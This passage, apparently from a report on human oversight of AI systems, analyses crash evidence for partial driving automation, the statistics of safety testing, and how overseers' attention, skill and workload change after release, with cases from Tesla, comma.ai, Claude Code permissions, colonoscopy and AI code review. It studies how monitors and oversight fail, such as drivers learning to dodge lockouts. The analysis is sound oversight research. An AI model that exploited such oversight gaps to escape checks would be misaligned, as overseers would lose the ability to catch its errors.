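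Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, studied police-reported crashes from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She included only crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead or left its lane unintentionally, because a benefit should be easiest to find there. She calculated crashes per mile using mileage estimated from odometer readings, and adjusted for the state, the model year, and the driver's age and gender. The table compares cars that had Level 2 with cars that had only the relevant emergency feature. A ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

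| Cars and type of crash | Highways | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) | No significant difference |

Cicchino found that Nissans with the system had these crashes about a quarter less often on highways than Nissans without it. The difference was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Something else about those cars or their owners therefore probably explains much of the difference.

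Better headlights could explain some of the difference between Nissans with Level 2 systems and those with lane departure prevention alone. On highways in the dark, the Level 2 cars had 43% fewer lane departures, but they were also more likely to have decent headlights. Other IIHS research suggests that such headlights prevent about 15% of single-vehicle crashes at night. That is well below 43%, although the interval around the 43% estimate is wide enough to include 15%.

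The slow-road comparison also has a weakness, because Cicchino knew each group's total miles but not how many were on highways. Suppose owners without the system drove 30% of their miles on highways and owners with it drove 40%. Per mile on each kind of road, the ratio for hitting the vehicle ahead would be about 0.56 on highways and 0.67 elsewhere, instead of the table's 0.74 and 0.57. The system would look more useful on highways, but part of the odd difference on slow roads would remain.

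### What unknown use does to the result

Cicchino also didn't know how often drivers switched the system on, and other studies suggest that many rarely do. In a trial of Volvo's system, drivers used it for 8% to 20% of their highway miles on average, depending on the version, and individuals ranged from 0.2% to 65%. Among owners of cars with General Motors' Super Cruise, 28% never used it.

Low use makes a real effect hard to detect. If drivers have the system on for a share *u* of their highway miles, and crash *k* times as often per mile with it on as with it off, then

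measured ratio = 1 − *u* + *u* × *k*.

With *u* at 20%, a system that halves the crash rate while it is on lowers the ratio only to 0.9. A system that prevents every crash lowers it to 0.8, and one that raises the crash rate by 85% raises it to 1.17. All three values fall inside the interval for the BMWs, so at that level of use the BMW study can't distinguish a nearly perfect system from a dangerous one.

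The same formula also casts doubt on the Nissan result. At 20% use, the ratio can't fall below 0.8, however good the system is, but the estimates for the Nissans were 0.74 and 0.75. If Nissan owners used their systems about as much as the Volvo drivers did, chance or other differences must account for at least some of the gap.

### Why the institute calls it a convenience

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, has compared partial automation to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats. Emergency features stay on for most trips, and good evidence shows that they work. In Cicchino's data, collision warnings and emergency braking roughly halved the rate at which Rogues hit the vehicle ahead on highways. Drivers have to switch Level 2 on, by contrast, and several studies have found that they look away from the road and do other things more when they use it.

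Level 2 systems could also prevent only a small share of crashes. Unintended lane departures and rear-end collisions on interstates made up 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021. If drivers used Level 2 for half of their interstate miles, a perfect system could prevent about 3% of all crashes, and emergency features would prevent some of those anyway.

Cicchino wants people to treat Level 2 as a convenience until strong evidence shows that it prevents crashes. This puts the burden of proof on those who claim a safety benefit, much as Green wants governments to assume that oversight fails until someone shows that it works. Her results don't show that the systems make driving more dangerous. A carmaker could fairly reply that Level 2 is worth having if it makes long journeys less tiring and leaves the crash rate unchanged. It would pass the average standard if the crash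 rate really is unchanged.

The cars are now seven to 13 model years old, and their systems required hands on the wheel. Newer systems may prevent more crashes, or drivers using them may pay less attention. In a 2022 study that Cicchino cites, Leslie and colleagues compared General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. They looked at the same types of crash on highways and reported no meaningful difference in risk. Because they also compared cars by whether they had the system, low use would have hidden a moderate effect there too.

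### Carmakers' miles per crash

Some carmakers can count miles driven with the system on, which outside researchers usually can't. Tesla has published crash rates for its cars with Autopilot on and for its cars with only the emergency features active. Because both groups are Teslas, the comparison removes most of the effect of car age. It controls less well for differences between drivers, since people who like Autopilot may drive differently from people who leave it off. It also doesn't account for the type of road, so Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures in 2024 for the amount of freeway driving. Cicchino reports that the adjusted rates were closer together than the ones Tesla published.

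Crash rates depend heavily on the type of road. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of the miles that Americans drove but had only 10% of the crashes. If people used a Level 2 system only on interstates and it had no effect on safety, cars would still travel 2.6 times as far between crashes with the system on as the average American car does.

Takeovers can distort the figures further. A driver who sees a crash coming usually brakes or grabs the wheel, which switches the system off. If the carmaker counts only crashes in which the system was on at impact, it leaves out those in which the driver took over too late. Counting every crash within some period after a takeover fixes this, but it also includes crashes in which the driver took over for an unrelated reason.

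These biases multiply. Suppose a system has no effect on crashes, but its users crash 30% less often than average on the same roads because their cars are newer and they are more careful. Suppose also that the carmaker leaves out a quarter of the crashes because the driver had just taken over. With these two invented figures and the factor of 2.6 for interstates, the carmaker could advertise about five times as many miles between crashes as the national average.

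A fairer comparison would follow the same owners along the same stretches of highway with the system on and off. LeBlanc and colleagues came fairly close to this in a 2023 field study of Cadillac drivers, which Cicchino also describes. In similar surroundings, hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than with the driver in control. That is some evidence in favour of Level 2. But drivers tend to switch these systems off on bends, where running off the road is more likely, and a driver who isn't watching the road won't brake hard even when it's necessary.

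### The Standing General Order

Since 2021, a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving Level 2 systems and self-driving cars. A crash counts if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Tesla autopilot fsd crash report delay nhtsa*, so it counts even if the driver took over at the last second. Stempel reported in August 2025 that companies had between one and five days to file after learning of a crash, and that NHTSA had revised the requirements that April.

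By around that time Tesla had reported over 2,300 crashes, and it accounted for 40 of the 43 fatal ones in the data. These counts don't show that Tesla's system is the most dangerous, because the order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. A company whose customers use its system more can report more crashes even if each mile is safer.

A company also can't report a crash that it doesn't know about. Suppose two carmakers' systems are each involved in 100 reportable crashes over the same number of miles. If one company's cars send back enough data to reveal 90 of them, and the other company hears about only 15 from police and lawyers, the first company's system will appear six times as dangerous.

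In comments to NHTSA on extending its crash-reporting order, Consumer Reports (2026) described how Ford learned of two fatal crashes involving its hands-free system, BlueCruise. Ford found out about one after two weeks, from a social media post, and about the other after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company. Its cars were already sending it data on how people used the system, but Ford hadn't set up that programme to report crashes.

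Those investigators worked for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concluded that NHTSA's data on such crashes is probably not comprehensive. Carmakers differed in how many incidents they reported and where they got their information. Ford's data programmes didn't transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. No federal rule requires cars to record what a partial automation system was doing, so the police, the regulator and sometimes the carmaker may be unable to find out.

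Even Tesla's reports have had gaps. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened, many of them in a single batch. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In March 2026, NHTSA added that limits in how Tesla stored and labelled its data could have caused it to under-report one type of crash. Missing crashes make a system look safer than it is, and nobody knows how many are missing for each company.

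### How many miles it takes

Suppose those gaps were closed, and NHTSA knew every death and every mile. It would still need a lot of miles. If deaths occur at random, the rule of thumb from the controllability test applies to miles as well. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r* deaths per mile, the number of miles without a death has to be at least

*n* = 3.0 / *r*.

If the death rate *r* is 1.09 per 100 million miles, roughly the American average, the required distance *n* is about 275 million miles without a death. Any deaths over that distance would increase the number of miles required.

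| Deaths observed | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 | Observed deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 0 |
| 1 | 435 million | 0.23 |
| 2 | 578 million | 0.35 |
| 5 | 965 million | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.56 billion | 0.64 |

Good systems will often fail the shortest of these tests, which is to complete the first 275 million miles without a death. A system that halves the death rate has only a 22% chance of passing. An investigator would need about 13 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that a system 20% safer than average is safer.

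Whether that is practical depends on the size of the fleet. About 3.2 million Teslas in the United States have Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the company's more capable Level 2 system, which also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes. If each covered 1,000 miles a year with FSD on, they would reach 13 billion miles in about four years. Comma.ai sells a device that adds Level 2 driving to ordinary cars, and about 30,000 of its recent models are in use. If each covered 10,000 miles a year, they would need more than 40 years to reach the same total.

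Choosing the comparison rate is harder than collecting the miles. The rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes old cars, drunk drivers and country roads. If the owners of new cars on highways would have a rate of only 0.5 without the system, the requirement rises from 275 million miles without a death to 600 million.

Comparing a system's record with the national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles can also be unfair to the system. The national figure counts each death once, but a death in a collision between two vehicles belongs in the record of both. If half of all deaths happen in two-vehicle crashes, the average vehicle is involved in about 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles.

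Investigators can get an answer much sooner by counting injuries or police-reported crashes, which are far more common than deaths. But these counts could fall while deaths rise. A Level 2 system might prevent many small collisions in slow traffic by keeping its distance, and add a few at full speed in which nobody brakes.

### Federal investigations of Tesla and comma.ai

NHTSA can investigate a defect without a crash rate. Its investigators look for a failure that recurs, and they opened an inquiry into FSD in October 2024 after just four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more incidents for analysis.

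FSD relies only on cameras to see the road, and glare or something in the air can blind them. NHTSA is examining whether the system detects this and warns the driver in time. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until just before the impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, but when NHTSA wrote its notice it didn't know which cars had the update. Low sun that blinds a camera can also dazzle a driver, so the AI may have failed in these crashes when its overseer was least able to help.

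NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened a second inquiry that October into offences such as running red lights and crossing into opposing lanes. It covers about 2.9 million Teslas, and in March 2026 Electrek put the number of incidents at 58. The third inquiry is the audit of Tesla's late crash reports. All three appear to be still open. The ten newest investigations on NHTSA's list, dated October 23 to November 19, 2026, include nothing further on FSD.

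Reports of deaths have continued. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, described a crash in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. A month later, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal filings. Redactions in the public versions of the records for both reports make it harder for outsiders to work out what went wrong.

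NHTSA opened a newer investigation, into comma.ai, on September 21, 2026. The company's devices run openpilot, an open-source driving program. Electrek's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026) describes five crashes in which cars hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others. NHTSA's early review suggests that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead. The agency also quotes advertising in which comma.ai promises hours of driving without intervention, although the company tells drivers in its fine print to stay alert at all times.

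The count of those five crashes means little without the number of miles driven. Suppose all three deaths had happened within one year. If each of the 30,000 devices had been used for 10,000 miles that year, we would expect about 3.3 deaths at the national rate, so three would be ordinary. At 2,000 miles each, we would expect 0.65 deaths, and three would be almost five times that number.

The records on openpilot have gaps as well. Electrek could find only four of the five crash reports in NHTSA's public data. Comma.ai said the device in a fatal Louisiana crash seemed to have been running third-party software. If owners can change the software, error rates may differ between devices, and an average over them would combine several different systems.

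### The average driver and the weakest ones

These records are decent evidence that the older systems did not greatly reduce a car's total number of crashes. People used the systems too little to have that effect, and they used them on roads that were already fairly safe. The average standard depends on a narrower comparison, between a mile driven with the system on and the same mile with it off, and the public evidence on that is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm. A regulator deciding today would rely mostly on its view of who bears the burden of proof.

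Weak drivers are over-represented in crash reports. In the original worked example, a tenth of the overseers account for 64% of the harm. A regulator reading those crash reports would find inattentive people in most of them, even though the system does better than no AI on average. A large share of distracted drivers in crash reports is therefore not evidence that a system fails the average standard, and it doesn't show how many such drivers there are.

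Videos of sleeping drivers also can't show how common the behavior is. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports on a letter from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, who cited an NBC News count of 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Most people who fall asleep at the wheel aren't filmed, so the videos could come from a few dozen reckless people or from a habit that thousands share.

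An investigator measuring the harm rate among the weakest tenth of drivers has to identify them by something other than their crashes. Tesla's records of "strikeouts", like those it had for George McGee, would be a reasonable start. Tesla could sort drivers by their strikeouts in one year and compare their crashes per mile in the next, much as Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill on one set of cases and their improvement on another.

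The weakest tenth of overseers would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If they do a tenth of the driving, the whole fleet would have to drive 2.75 billion miles, which would take Tesla a little under a year at 1,000 miles per car. A company with a fleet that size could test its system against the weakest-overseer standard fairly quickly, but outsiders can't because the data collected under the Standing General Order don't include drivers who ignored the warnings and didn't crash.

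## How deployment changes who oversees and how well

Testing the weakest tenth of a fleet's drivers could take even Tesla most of a year. By then, many drivers would have grown used to the system, and others would have just bought the car. Reader studies and tests of permission prompts have the same problem, because releasing a product changes who oversees it and how well they oversee it.

Four processes can raise the average miss rate after release. Less careful people may adopt the system, and people who already use it may check less. Users' skills may decline, or may never form if they learn the job with the AI. Employers may give each person more to check.

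### How a better AI can lead to more harm

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads often put a safety driver behind the wheel to take over when the software fails. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University has argued that such a car can become more dangerous as its software improves. Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that this is because people's ability to deal with failures depends on how often failures happen, though not in simple proportion.

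Koopman divides the software's progress into five regions. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the argument works.

| How often the car fails | What happens to supervision | Dangerous errors per 10,000 miles | Miss rate | Harms per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every few seconds | The safety driver should end the test | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Fairly often | The driver stays alert but may tire or react badly | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
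| Infrequently | The driver loses focus | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Very rarely, usually with a warning | Even a distracted driver can often take over in time | 0.05 | 40% | 0.02 |
| Almost never | The driver has almost nothing to do | 0.001 | 90% | 0.0009 |

The middle row shows what Koopman calls the valley of degraded supervision. The car makes a tenth as many errors as in the row above, but the driver misses 30 times as large a share of them, so harm triples. Koopman therefore warns companies not to relax supervision as their software matures. Safety drivers' alertness needs closer checks at that stage, until the car without supervision is nearly as safe as a human driver.

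Koopman's curves are hypothetical too, so they don't show where the valley lies or whether every system passes through one. But Koopman and Osyk suggest that a similar analysis could apply to cars sold to the public that need supervision. The owners of those cars have no employer to train them or check that they are watching.

The general condition follows from the harm-rate formula. If the error rate goes from *e*₀ to *e*₁ and the miss rate from *m*₀ to *m*₁, harm rises when

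*e*₁ × *m*₁ > *e*₀ × *m*₀, which is the same as *m*₁/*m*₀ > *e*₀/*e*₁.

Harm rises when the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. The miss rate cannot exceed 100%, so in the original worked example, where it averages 12.5%, it can grow at most eightfold. A new version that makes fewer than an eighth as many errors must therefore reduce harm, even if every overseer stops looking, but a smaller improvement might not.

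### The worked example after release

Suppose the maker halves the AI's error rate, while the weak overseers' share of activity grows from 10% to 30%. Careful overseers still miss 5% of errors and weak ones 80%. Harm rates are per 1,000 actions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI's harmful errors per 1,000 actions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average miss rate | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Harm rate under careful overseers | 0.05 | 0.025 |
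| Harm rate under weak overseers | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average harm rate | 0.125 | 0.1375 |

The average miss rate grows by a factor of 2.2 while the error rate halves, so the average harm rate rises by 10%, even though the harm rate halves under each kind of overseer. The average would have fallen if weak overseers' share had stayed below about 27%.

Whether the public is worse off depends on where the extra weak overseers came from. If they used to be careful, the same million actions now cause about 138 harms instead of 125. The actions would have caused about 63 if everyone had stayed careful.

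The result is different if they are new users. Suppose the careful overseers still handle 900,000 actions, and newcomers bring the weak overseers' total from 100,000 to about 386,000. The newcomers previously did their 286,000 actions without the AI and caused 57 harms, at the usual rate of 0.2 per 1,000. Total harm across everyone falls slightly, from 182 to 177, because the improvement for existing users outweighs the newcomers' increase, which is 57 more harms with the AI than without it. A regulator who tracked only the system's average harm rate would see the same increase in both cases.

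A regulator who tracked only the weakest overseers would see an improvement, because the tail average for the worst 10% falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Weak overseers already filled that tenth and still do, so adding more of them doesn't raise the average.

### New users

The group of people overseeing a successful product can change quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. A random sample of users in early January would therefore have represented at most half of the users by mid-February. Anthropic has also found that, on the code-hosting site GitHub, the share of projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

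Those figures don't show whether newcomers are worse overseers, but in code review they could be. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners dealt with 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers with 57%. If the beginners' share of the reviewing rose from 10% to 50%, and advanced programmers did the rest, the average miss rate would rise from 47% to 63%. The agent would have to make about a quarter fewer errors to keep the harm rate the same. These estimates are rough at best, because the experiment had so few people in either group.

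Newcomers may also be more cautious than people who have grown comfortable with the product. If so, an influx of new users could temporarily raise the catch rate and hide a decline among existing users.

### Drivers' attention over a month

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) filmed 29 Boston-area drivers over four weeks as they got used to a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. Analysts then recorded how much of their highway driving the drivers spent on distractions such as using a phone or the car's screen, eating or grooming. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups.

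| Drivers | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | No assistance, weeks 1–2 | No assistance, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either update (10) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Between the updates (10) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| After both updates (9) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

The 20 drivers who took part before the last update were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second half of the month, they were more distracted with it, so testing them only in the first fortnight would have led to the wrong conclusion about the second.

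The drivers with the newest software were distracted from the start. The first update had kept the automatic steering on more continuously, which may have made the car seem more trustworthy. But these drivers also drove more miles, and their training emphasized the system's benefits more, so the software may not be the reason.

The sharp increases rest on very little driving. Drivers who took part between the updates used Pilot Assist for 2.4 hours in the first two weeks and 0.6 hours in the next two, and 24.7% of 0.6 hours is about nine minutes. One person eating a meal could account for much of that. The increase in this group was statistically significant, but the increase among drivers who took part before both updates narrowly missed significance. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that signs of disengagement more than doubled over a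 month of using Pilot Assist. That result comes from an earlier analysis of largely the same data, so it isn't independent support.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people for a month as they used Tesla's Autopilot for the first time. If the car detected no hands on the wheel, it gave increasingly urgent warnings, then slowed down and disabled the automatic steering for the rest of the trip. Over the month, the drivers looked away from the road more, did other things more often and triggered more initial warnings. But they also responded faster, so fewer warnings escalated and fewer drivers lost access to the system.

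Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers learned how long they could do something else before the car imposed a real penalty. A carmaker that counted only lockouts would have thought the drivers were becoming more attentive. Faster responses still have some value, since a driver who quickly puts a hand on the wheel may also look up.

Neither study measured how often drivers caught the car's errors, and a driver who is eating may still notice that traffic has stopped. The studies make it likely that drivers miss a larger share of errors over the first weeks of use, but they don't show how much larger, or whether the change continues after a month.

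### Permission settings and interruptions

Claude Code users can write rules that let certain commands run without a permission prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program, which could delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

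New users presumably start without any rules, so rapid growth in their numbers should have lowered the share. It rose instead, so existing users were probably handing over more decisions. Rules also stay in place until someone removes them, so a rule added out of impatience can affect months of later work.

How much these rules reduce safety depends on who writes them. Suppose the rules stop half of dangerous commands from producing a prompt. For users who would have blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the miss rate rises from 86% to 93%, and harm rises by only 8%. For users who would have blocked 95%, the miss rate rises from 5% to 52.5%, and harm rises more than tenfold. We can't tell from Anthropic's figures whether careful or careless users wrote the rules.

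The arrangement behind these figures also changed within weeks. Auto mode, the default for many users since August, ignores the broadest rules and sends the commands they cover to the automatic check. In one day, a maker can change how thousands of people oversee its product, though their habits take months to change.

Anthropic's earlier data offer some evidence that oversight doesn't simply decline as users gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving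 in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of errors caught. In a sample that Anthropic had its Claude model classify, 32% of interruptions were classified as users supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some interruptions came from users who wanted to take over the next step. New users also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a command at the prompt.

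Turns may also get longer when nobody has to approve each step. If a new user's turn contains five actions and an experienced user's contains 15, interruption rates of 5% and 9% per turn equal 1 and 0.6 interruptions per 100 actions. The experienced user would then intervene less often for the same amount of work.

The comparison may reflect differences between users rather than changes in their behavior. It covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, so the experienced users were unusually active and may have approved more automatically from the start.

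Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If every intervention corrects an error, this 39% fall could mean that the agent made fewer errors, that people caught a smaller share of them, or both. The higher success rate suggests that the agent's improvement explains at least part of the fall.

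### Loss of skill

Overseers who still pay attention may become less able to catch errors. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after, when the doctors were using it for other patients.

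Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these unaided examinations before and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Many patients have no adenoma, so the miss rate is unknown. If 40% of patients had one, the doctors missed 29% of those patients before and 44% afterwards. If they missed the software's errors at the same rates, the software would have to make about a third fewer errors to keep the harm rate the same.

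Budzyń and colleagues didn't assign patients at random, so a change in the season or the kind of patients could explain some of the decline. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept it but searched less thoroughly because they had got used to the software directing their eyes.

A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

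| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse afterwards, five did better and two did about the same.

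Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the loss disappears once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors were still using it for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. That would be good news for doctors' careers but wouldn't help much with oversight, since people who oversee an AI are still using it. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline, though ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss.

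All the Norwegian doctors had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so the trial can't show what happens to people who learn with AI from their first day. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) worry that such people may never gain the knowledge they need to step in. They also describe a feedback loop in which developers train agents on the responses of overseers who have stopped checking properly. Training would then reward the errors those overseers let through, as in the experiments on human feedback. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and long-term studies of people overseeing agents are still scarce.

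Lost skill also distorts the comparison with people working without AI. Suppose years of relying on the AI raise the unaided harm rate in the original worked example from 0.2 to 0.3 per 1,000 actions. The AI's advantage then grows from 0.075 to 0.175, although the AI hasn't improved. The higher harm rate is the right one for deciding whether to withdraw the AI tomorrow, but a regulator asking whether its introduction made people safer should use the original rate.

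### More work for each overseer

An AI that produces work faster gives people more to check. Anthropic's business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. If reviewers work the same hours, they have 20% less time for each one. Total harm can also rise with volume even if reviewers catch the same share of errors.

Code review has changed as AI has taken on more of it. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects between May 2022 and February 2026. They compared each project's reviews before it had AI reviewers, after language models began commenting on the code, and after it added agents that can run tools and look up the project's context.

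Review time fell from 8.5 to 6 days per thousand lines of code in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 days in those that moved rapidly to agents. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on the earlier language models. Dividing by the number of lines can exaggerate an improvement, because two days spent on 400 lines looks twice as fast as two days spent on 200. But reviews longer than two days also became less common, so at least some of the speed-up is probably real.

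Humans came to do very little in many reviews. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents inspected the change in 75% to 95% of cases and posted a summary, and a person replied with one short comment. One project merged a change after a person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me."

Zhong and colleagues found no improvement in quality, which they judged by warning signs in the review process, such as missing context or very large changes. In the periods with AI reviewers, 69% to 76% of human-only reviews had at least one warning sign, compared with 78% to 94% of those involving AI. Most of the gap comes from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests, which appeared in 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of those involving agents. This sign is almost inevitable when one agent reviews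 everything in a project, so it is weak evidence of whether more bugs got through.

Zhong and colleagues didn't count the defects that reviewers missed, and they stress that their study shows associations rather than causes. It does show that many people now confirm an agent's inspection instead of doing their own. In the earlier experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from an AI's review found few problems beyond its list, so it wouldn't be surprising if people who rely on an agent's inspection missed more of the defects it overlooked.

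Open-source projects can't show what employers do with the time AI saves. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, AI cut the reading workload by 44%. With the same cut, a hospital could give radiologists almost 80% more time for each reading, or have them screen more women at the same pace. If it pushed them to read faster than the radiologists in the trial did, the trial's results might no longer apply.

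### How long a test result stays valid

A pre-release test samples a population that the release will change. Even a perfectly random sample consists of people who have barely used the product and excludes those who will adopt it later. An approval that relies on their catch rate should therefore expire unless the maker measures the rate again.

A regulator could set the date by working out how much the miss rate can rise before the system fails. If *L* is the highest acceptable harm rate, *e* the error rate, *m* the measured miss rate and *g* the monthly rise in the miss rate, the system reaches the limit after

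*T* = (*L*/*e* − *m*) / *g* months.

In the original worked example, the limit of 0.2 allows an average miss rate of 20%, and the measured rate is 12.5%. If the rate rises by one percentage point a month, the result holds for seven and a half months. If it rises by three points a month, the result holds for two and a half. Nobody knows the monthly rise, *g*, before release, so the first approval should be short, and the regulator can make later ones longer if the miss rate proves stable.

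Repeating the measurement is practical for some products. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12.5% to 20%, a maker needs about 375 overseers in each round, with one planted error each. A company with a coding agent could do that in a day. A carmaker can't safely plant steering errors on public roads, so it would have to rely on signs such as where drivers look. A badly chosen sign can mislead, as in the Autopilot study, where lockouts fell as drivers looked away more.

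Each round should include some people from the previous round and a fresh sample of current users. If the returning people still miss 12.5% of errors but the fresh sample misses 27.5%, the increase is probably due to newcomers. If both groups miss more than before, people are probably checking less, losing skill or handling too much work. However, the returning people may be watching for another planted error, which would make them seem better than they are.

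A new version of the AI, a new default setting or a doubling of the user base could each make last month's result obsolete, so the system should be reassessed after such changes, even if the result hasn't reached its expiry date. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight of agents will require new ways of monitoring them after release.

Even if a regulator gives overseers no credit, and so can ignore changes in their attention, the system's error rate can change after release. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand of Claude Code's turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across new models, which suggests it came partly from people giving the agent more ambitious work. An error rate measured on October's tasks might therefore have underestimated the rate on January's.

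## Whether monitoring and training overseers can make the weakest ones safer

When a retest shows that overseers have become worse, the maker has to respond. It can warn overseers who stop paying attention, lock out those who ignore the warnings, train overseers, or give them less to check. If weak overseers become rare enough or careful enough, the system will get the same verdict under the average standard and the weakest-overseer standard, so a regulator won't have to choose between them.

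### How many weak overseers a monitor has to find

Suppose that the maker in the original worked example adds a monitor that locks out three-quarters of the weak overseers and none of the careful ones. Of every 100 actions the system used to handle, it now handles 92.5, and weak overseers are responsible for only 2.5 of those. The average miss rate becomes

(90 × 5% + 2.5 × 80%) / 92.5 = 7.0%.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
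|---|---|---|
| Weak overseers' share of activity | 10% | 2.7% |
| Average miss rate | 12.5% | 7.0% |
| Average harm rate per 1,000 actions | 0.125 | 0.07 |
| Average of the worst 10%, per 1,000 actions | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Harm rate under a weak overseer still using the system | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The tail average falls substantially but stays above the limit of 0.2, so the two standards still give different results. They would give the same result if the monitor locked out about 82% of the weak overseers. If the monitor fails to detect a weak overseer, the people under that overseer are no safer than before, because the overseer still misses 80% of errors.

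People who are locked out usually go on doing the work themselves, just as a dangerous driver can keep driving after a carmaker locks them out of automated steering. Total harm falls from 125 to 80 per million actions if the locked-out people cause 0.2 harms per 1,000 actions unaided, but rises to about 148 if they cause 1.1.

A lockout also depends on weak overseers being a fixed group of people. If everyone is instead inattentive a tenth of the time, there is no distinct group to remove, and the maker needs alerts that quickly regain people's attention.

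### Two crashes with BlueCruise

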